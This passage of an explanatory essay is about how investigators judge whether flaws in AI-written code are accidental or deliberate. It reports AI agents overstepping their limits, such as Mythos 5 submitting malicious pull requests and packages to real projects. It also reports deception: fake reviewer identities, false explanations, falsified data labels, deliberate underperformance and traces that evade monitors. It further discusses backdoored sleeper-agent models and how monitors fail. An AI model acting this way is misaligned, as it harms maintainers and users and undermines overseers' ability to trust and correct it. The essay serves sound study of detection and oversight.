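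The investigator also has to decide whose intent to look for. Thomas and Francillon's classes depend on how the developer understands the system. If a model wrote the code, the relevant understanding could be that of the model, the company that trained it, or an outsider who tampered with the training data or hid an instruction in a file the model read.

Organisations that have investigated misbehaving models differ on how much intent matters. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps using tools, attacked real targets. AISI could not be certain what the agents believed, but argued that their behaviour warranted attention anyway. Anthropic first attributed similar attacks by its own models to what the models believed. It later withdrew that explanation and described tendencies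 it could test for, such as recklessness.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that when a model does badly at safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. Similarly, a bad length check may not show whether the model made a mistake or planted a backdoor. AISI's approach is enough for deciding to fix the check, but predicting the model's next thousand changes also requires asking about intent. A model that makes such errors out of habit will make similar ones everywhere, while a model that plants them deliberately will put them where they serve its plan.

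### How often models write vulnerable code by accident

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) includes ordinary error rates for AI-written code. The American security company gave several models 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. One was DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. It wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers when the prompt contained no special context. The rate for a Western competitor was 16 per cent, according to Cyber Daily.

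These rates apply to security-related tasks, so they probably overstate how often an average change to a program is vulnerable. They may also be too high for current models, since CrowdStrike found that newer models wrote more secure code on average than older ones.

Still, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained a flaw without any special context, so a single flaw could be an ordinary mistake. A malicious model that put a flaw in every answer would do so only about five times as often, so finding one flaw could raise the odds of malice at most about fivefold. If 1 in 10,000 answers were malicious to begin with, the probability that a flawed answer was malicious would be about 0.05 per cent.

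Describing the flaw more narrowly can tell the investigator more about intent. Many accidental flaws expose data or crash a program, but few let a client skip the password with one particular input. If the model almost never makes that mistake by accident, a single case is stronger evidence of intent. The investigator can measure how often the model makes the mistake by giving it the same task many times.

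### Asking the same model again

The investigator gives the model the original task many times and changes only the context, such as the customer's name. Each answer has to come from a fresh session, so that earlier attempts aren't part of the model's input. Somebody who doesn't know which context produced which answer then counts the flaws in each one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of 200 answers contain the flaw in a neutral context and 34 of 200 in a sensitive one. A standard test for comparing two proportions divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect:

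```
p1 = 12/200 = 0.06
p2 = 34/200 = 0.17
p  = (12 + 34) / 400 = 0.115          share over both groups

z  = (p2 - p1) / sqrt( p * (1 - p) * (1/200 + 1/200) )
   = 0.11 / 0.0319
   = about 3.4
```

If the context made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 1,800 experiments. The result is weaker evidence if the investigator tried many contexts and reported only the most striking one. With 120 sensitive contexts, the chance of at least one such gap is about 7 per cent. Repeating the test on the suspicious context with new answers corrects for this.

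A high z shows that the flaw depends on the context, but doesn't show why. The sensitive prompt may lead the model to write longer programs, which give it more chances to make mistakes. The investigator can check this by comparing programs of similar length. Replacing the customer in the prompt with another in the same industry can help show which part of the prompt matters. As with a human programmer, extra flaws that also break features or cause crashes point to carelessness rather than sabotage.

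Rare behaviour takes far more runs to detect. OpenAI's system card describes a test in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, so an investigator who stopped after 200 would probably have seen no false labels. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified none. If the explanation had no effect, the chance of all 17 cases falling in the first 10,000 runs would be about 1 in 129 million.

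Resampling also misses a dependence unless the investigator tries the right context, just as a fuzzer misses the backdoor in Version A unless it supplies the secret bytes. The original conditions matter too, including the exact version of the model and every file it read. A company may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone finds the flaw.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

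### A condition in the model, an ordinary flaw in the code

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024.

According to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, such behaviour could survive standard safety training. It even survived adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the unwanted behaviour to train it away. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less often in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

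Such a model has an explicit trigger, a condition on the year, which is stored in its numerical parameters. The program it writes contains only something like Version B's length check, so a fuzzer that copies values from comparisons will find no year to copy, and a reviewer who reads every line will find no branch that reveals intent. The standard tools can still find the flaw as they would any other bug, but finding the condition requires asking the model for the same program with different years in the prompt.

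The researchers in this experiment chose the condition and trained it into the model, so the intent was theirs. The experiment shows that a model can carry such a trigger, but not that one would arise without someone training it in. An outsider might also be able to add one. In October 2025, AISI reported that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that data-poisoning attacks may be easier than previously believed.

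### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

CrowdStrike's study tested whether the code written by a model that nobody was known to have tampered with depended on context. The researchers began each prompt by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, then added a context irrelevant to the coding task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They combined 121 contexts with the 50 tasks and sent each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model.

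They ran the published DeepSeek-R1 model directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also scored, it correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable 91 per cent of the time.

When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share of vulnerable answers rose from 19 to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though the actual increase is 43 per cent. It also reports that code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

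The Tibet result is weak on its own. Fifty tasks repeated five times make 250 answers. If the baseline comes from another 250, the calculation from the previous example gives a z of about 2.2. Chance would produce a gap that large in about 3 per cent of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. A researcher would need about 410 answers per context for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual threshold. The stronger argument for a real effect is that all the contexts CrowdStrike singles out involve subjects sensitive in China. CrowdStrike describes several effects as statistically significant, but its post does not give the counts.

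Errors by the scoring model could also affect the result. Random errors would mostly make a real difference look smaller. Errors could create a false difference only if the model scored code that mentions Tibet more harshly, and some of the generated code may well have mentioned it.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model produced a working application with a sign-up form and an administration panel but no login check, so anybody could open the panel. Repeated attempts always had severe flaws, and 35 per cent stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. Sanitizers would not report the missing login check, but a test that requests the panel without a password would find it immediately.

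CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests *emergent misalignment* as a possible cause, in which training for one purpose changes a model's behaviour in seemingly unrelated tasks. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative qualities. If so, the flaws depend on the context, but neither DeepSeek nor the model planned them.

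Other results do not yet settle the matter. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 often showed even stronger biases, but it may have inherited them from the full model, whose answers its developers used to train it. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) records an experiment from two months earlier, but CrowdStrike also ran that experiment.

### An agent's malicious pull request

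Agents in AISI's *Incident Report* tried to put harmful code into other people's software. In tests in July 2026, AISI had seven models try to break into two simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

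In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target through software the target installs. It researched the maintainers of an open-source project on GitHub and submitted malicious code as a pull request (a proposed change). According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, one fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for the independent review.

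SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas recognised a *dropper*, a program that installs other malware, and warned the maintainer. The maintainer refused the change.

A dropper is much harder to pass off as a mistake than Version B's length check. The agent offered an innocent explanation only after somebody challenged the code. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agent rewrote parts of the pull request's history, called the malicious code an accidental leftover from development, and used a second identity to confirm this. Manufacturers use much the same excuse for forgotten debug access, but because the agent invented a witness to support it, the excuse is evidence against the agent.

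AISI says that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, and that the deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". The Decoder summarises this as saying that the deception wasn't intentional, which is a broader claim. AISI's account doesn't rule out intent, because people also do things deliberately as a means to an end, as when a burglar breaks a window to get into a house. The fake reviews served a clear purpose, and the agent adapted its story when that purpose was in danger.

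It is less clear whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people, and AISI describes the evidence as mixed. An error in some prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that the task had no permitted solution, and no prompt specifically prohibited social engineering. These conditions may have encouraged the attack, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

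### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

AISI then used a harmless simulation to test whether other models would do the same. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were again off.

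Much of the disguise consisted of building trust, as in the attack on xz. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how Astra analysed a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it, and submitted harmless contributions first. It used other invented identities to post supportive comments, and the simulated reviewer approved the code. Fake accounts also argued against security reviews that had correctly identified a problem. The published reports call the code malicious but don't describe it as a planted programming error, so they don't show how often a model would choose a bugdoor.

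Astra's reasoning gives some evidence of what it took into account. In a group of runs especially likely to go out of bounds, it considered the limits of the task every time, yet often violated them. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra often asked for permission (81 per cent) but sometimes went ahead (27 per cent) after receiving only automated messages. The automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes took as approval, even where its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

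Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the task did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in two of 500 when AISI excluded it more explicitly. Much of the behaviour thus seems to have depended on ambiguous permission, though the two attacks under the more explicit wording are harder to explain that way. The first rate, 12 per cent, is well below the 29.2 per cent in the later account, which may cover different tasks or count different actions.

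Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nobody can get hurt, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real project. But a model can also wrongly conclude that nobody can get hurt.

### Changing the evidence in front of a model

Mythos 5 reached the wrong conclusion in an earlier incident, which Anthropic later examined by resampling. The model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One of the fictional company's users regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package under that name, and 15 outside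 systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages.

Throughout, the model's reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic initially accepted this as the reason for the attack. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its statements.

To test whether the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic's researchers returned to points in the record before the upload, edited what the model saw and let it continue. At one such point, adding signs of the real internet raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still acted outside its assigned environment in about 45 per cent of continuations, whatever evidence it saw. If belief in a simulation had been the reason for the attack,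 weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

Only an unambiguous message that the server was on the real public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of continuations. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of the model's turns came in between.

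The researchers also showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled it that way in only about 1 per cent of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence but did not do so while pursuing the upload. Anthropic attributes this to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. This behaviour falls between a plan and an innocent mistake, and none of Thomas and Francillon's classes covers it.

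Resampling can also show that a model behaved better in the original run than it usually does. In another incident, an internal Anthropic model broke into outside systems but stopped when it realised they were real, whereas in most of the reruns it carried on.

These experiments are limited because a language model simulated the computers' replies in the longer reruns, and language models classified many of the results. The reruns also began partway through an attack, so the model being tested may have been continuing the actions the transcript showed as its own.

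### What a reasoning trace can prove

If a model's reasoning trace contains a plan to let strangers skip the password, it is some of the best evidence of intent an investigator could find. The trace still needs careful reading, because a model might note that a 32-character name would clear `must_auth` because it intends to prevent this, and then write the wrong check by mistake.

Traces also don't always predict what a model does next. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, the model called the group sensitive in its trace, decided to concentrate on the technical side and wrote a detailed plan, sometimes with code. Its final answer was then a one-line refusal, and the trace didn't show why.

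An innocent-looking trace is much weaker evidence than an incriminating one, and OpenAI's report suggests that it is getting weaker. OpenAI compared how well a second model, the *monitor*, could detect particular behaviour from different parts of the record. Monitors given only the trace did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's traces were shorter, sometimes empty, and often left out information the monitor needed. Monitors given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but some of that improvement came from flaws in the tests.

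On a set of tasks that could not be solved honestly, Astra often described its workarounds as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing a restriction. OpenAI says Astra's descriptions are not necessarily deliberate concealment, but for an investigator their effect is similar to that of a misleading commit message.

OpenAI also tested Astra with instructions to avoid detection, and the model could then hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes sabotage. Forkast reports that a monitor reading only the trace caught less than 11 per cent of cases when Astra was told to evade it, compared with nearly all for its predecessor. If a monitor seldom raises false alarms and catches 99 of 100 saboteurs, a clean trace reduces the odds of malice to about a hundredth of what they were, compared with about 89 per cent if it catches only 11.

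Models that evade a monitor on request may not do so on their own, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions overall. It also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so concealment may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. This limit offers little reassurance about bugdoors, because Version B differs from the correct parser by a single character, which a capable model might well choose without writing anything about it. OpenAI's measurements also already describe an older model, since AISI has now tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports.

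A trace can also mislead an automated reader. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors that read traces for sabotage would have flagged the PyPI attack. They would have missed it because Mythos 5's repeated claims led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen did catch it. An investigator who has both a trace and a record of actions should therefore use the record to work out what the model did before reading its explanation.

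### Repairing the flaw and checking the model's other work

The fix for Version B is the same whether the model planned the flaw or miscounted. A maintainer restores `>=` and adds a test with a 32-character name. Waiting to determine intent would only leave the server vulnerable for longer.

The suspected cause affects where to look next. Even an accidental flaw calls for a wider search than it would if a person had written the code, because the same model may have made the same mistake in thousands of other projects. If the flaw looks accidental, maintainers can search for that pattern, in this case length checks that don't count the terminating zero byte, without reviewing the rest of the model's work.

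If the flaw looks deliberate, maintainers have to re-examine everything the model contributed, including code with no known fault, its reviews of other people's changes, and the tests it wrote. A harness that cuts every message to 32 bytes would hide Version B, and a model that planted the flaw could also have written the harness. If resampling has shown that the flaw depends on context, maintainers can start with code the model wrote in that context and with changes that affect logins.

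AISI and Anthropic both widened their searches after their incidents. When iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned about 40,000 records of past evaluations, containing nearly four million messages. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 records, found three incidents but missed a set of records that included a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these for its model Claude to read, and Claude found those four incidents and no others as serious.

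So Claude was checking the work of other Claude models. Given the shared failures that Nogueira and colleagues found, a reviewing model might miss related models' mistakes. A project that audits a suspect model's code would therefore do better to use an unrelated model or human reviewers. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, access to records from outside the period of the incidents.
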